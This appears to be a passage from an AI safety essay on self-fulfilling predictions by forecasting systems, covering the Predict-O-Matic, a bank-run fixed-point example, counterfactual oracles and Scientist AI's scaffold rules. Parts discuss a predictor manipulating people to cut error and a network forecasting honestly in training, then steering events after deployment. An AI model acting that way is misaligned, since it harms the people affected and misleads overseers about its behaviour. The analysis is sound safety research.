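Demski explored this uncertainty in a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that a company trains to forecast almost anything. The characters argue about whether it will make self-fulfilling predictions when its only task is to be accurate. In the discussion that followed, Demski described a person who often asks the machine to predict their own behaviour and tends to do what it predicts. As the machine learns from the person's behaviour, that behaviour becomes more regular, and the forecasts that work best as suggestions survive. The person and the machine together approach a fixed point, even though neither is searching for one.

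John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a forecasting system would by default represent itself like any other object, without recognising that it was itself computing that object's next answer. Such a system would have no particular reason to search for reports that make themselves true. Critics replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the forecaster. Their reply seems plausible only if the training data contain enough about the forecaster for the network to represent it.

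A stronger worry, raised in the section on training history, is that very good predictors become consequentialists. Even an ordinary network has to select which information to focus on and which calculations to run. Training shapes these choices to reduce prediction error, so a very capable network might reduce error by any means it finds, including manipulating people.

The main reply is that training would correct any early attempt to steer events. If a network gave a slightly worse forecast to make later events easier to predict, its loss would rise, and no later gain could make up for it, because the data are fixed. Defenders of the worry answer that a clever enough network would recognise that it was in training and forecast honestly until its developers deployed it. But by the same reasoning, a network might forecast well in training and then print nonsense after deployment. Training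 fails to rule out steering after deployment, but that isn't a reason to expect it. A network would also have to pass through a stage when it couldn't reliably tell training from deployment, and any manipulation it tried in training by mistake would make its forecasts less accurate.

I find the reply convincing as an account of what the training signal rewards. It doesn't settle what an untested network will do in a new situation, and Hudson lists generalisation from historical data as one of four ways that a predictor could come to exploit its influence. (The others are search inside the model, selection pressures such as those in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and training methods not based on gradients.)

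### Learning that forecasts come true

A system can also make self-fulfilling predictions without trying to influence anything, if its data show that forecasts like its own usually come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The resulting probability is

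q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent.

Suppose the AI has learned from a fixed archive that the newspaper's forecasts are reliable. To predict the bank's fate, it must consider what the newspaper will publish, and it expects the forecast to match the outcome. If it adjusts its predictions of both until they agree, it will end at one of the fixed points. If it does this by repeatedly replacing the report with the resulting probability, any starting value below 60% leads to 10%, and any value between 60% and 100% leads to 90%. The bank's fate could then depend on an arbitrary initial guess.

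The archive could also influence the choice. If past forecasts were mostly gloomy, the AI might predict another gloomy one and report 90%, which would be correct. Its forecast would still be a prediction on the function view, even if it harmed the bank's customers, because its job is to match the event and new evidence would change it.

A system scored on the outcomes it influenced would do no better by reporting a 10% chance of a run, which saves the bank, than by reporting a 90% chance, because both reports have an expected squared error of 0.09. Reporting that a run is certain would lower the expected error to 0.054, because the probability of a run would then be 94.6%.

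### Hiding the forecast

Counterfactual oracles are question-answering systems that predict what would happen if nobody saw their answer. In the original proposal, a random device hides a small share of the answers until the outcome is known, and developers train the system only on those cases. In the game example, this would train the system to report 30%, the success rate without a published forecast. A report of 100% would score worse because a hidden report can't attract players.

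The answer becomes slightly wrong when people see it. Publishing 30% raises the game's chance of success to 34%. The gap could be much larger if the answer had more influence. For example, a forecast of an epidemic without a warning might be a poor guide to an epidemic after one. Training is also slow and expensive because developers learn only from cases where the answer was hidden.

Hidden answers can still reach the operators. Rubi and Johannes note that operators who don't get an answer will probably ask the question again in other words, and the second answer may affect the event. Having several oracles causes a similar problem. Suppose two companies each have an oracle that ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes account of the effect of the other's. If either forecast would affect the game in the same way as the original report, the two can agree only at 50%, the fixed point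 that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining a world in which such oracles can't exist, but they know of no way to train a system to predict that world.

### Is choosing a fixed point a form of control?

Scientist AI handles the problem without hiding the forecast. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the question of how probable an event is if the system releases the value q has a single correct answer, given the data and the prior. The scaffold therefore looks for a value satisfying

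q = Q(event | do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability. If several values qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, for example by taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

In the bank example, this rule would pick 10% over 90%, lowering the probability of a run by 80 percentage points. That is control, even though the released number is accurate. If the bank lost so much money that 10% was no longer self-consistent, the scaffold would have to replace it with the safest self-consistent value. So the rule to prefer less harm stays fixed, but the number isn't a set point. This is consistent with the design, which leaves any agency to the scaffold.

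If the scaffold chose a forecast at random instead of by a rule, the choice would have no aim, but the forecast would still help to save or ruin the bank. The scaffold could also withhold the forecast, but that too has consequences if people are used to getting one. An open rule therefore seems better than leaving the choice to a network's initial guess. But the quality of the choice depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm and on which rule the designers pick. For instance, a rule that favoured the most confident forecast would bring back the pressure toward predictability.

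The rules for cases with no fixed point need just as much care. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the scaffold could release a value that comes close to minimising the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from releasing it. In Hudson's intensive care unit, the gap is smallest when the forecast is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low, and the patients get no extra care. The guardrail might not prevent this, because it compares releasing a forecast with withholding it. If doctors also give no extra care when they have no forecast, releasing 70% adds no harm by that measure. A scaffold that released honest conditional forecasts would show the doctors that extra care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%.
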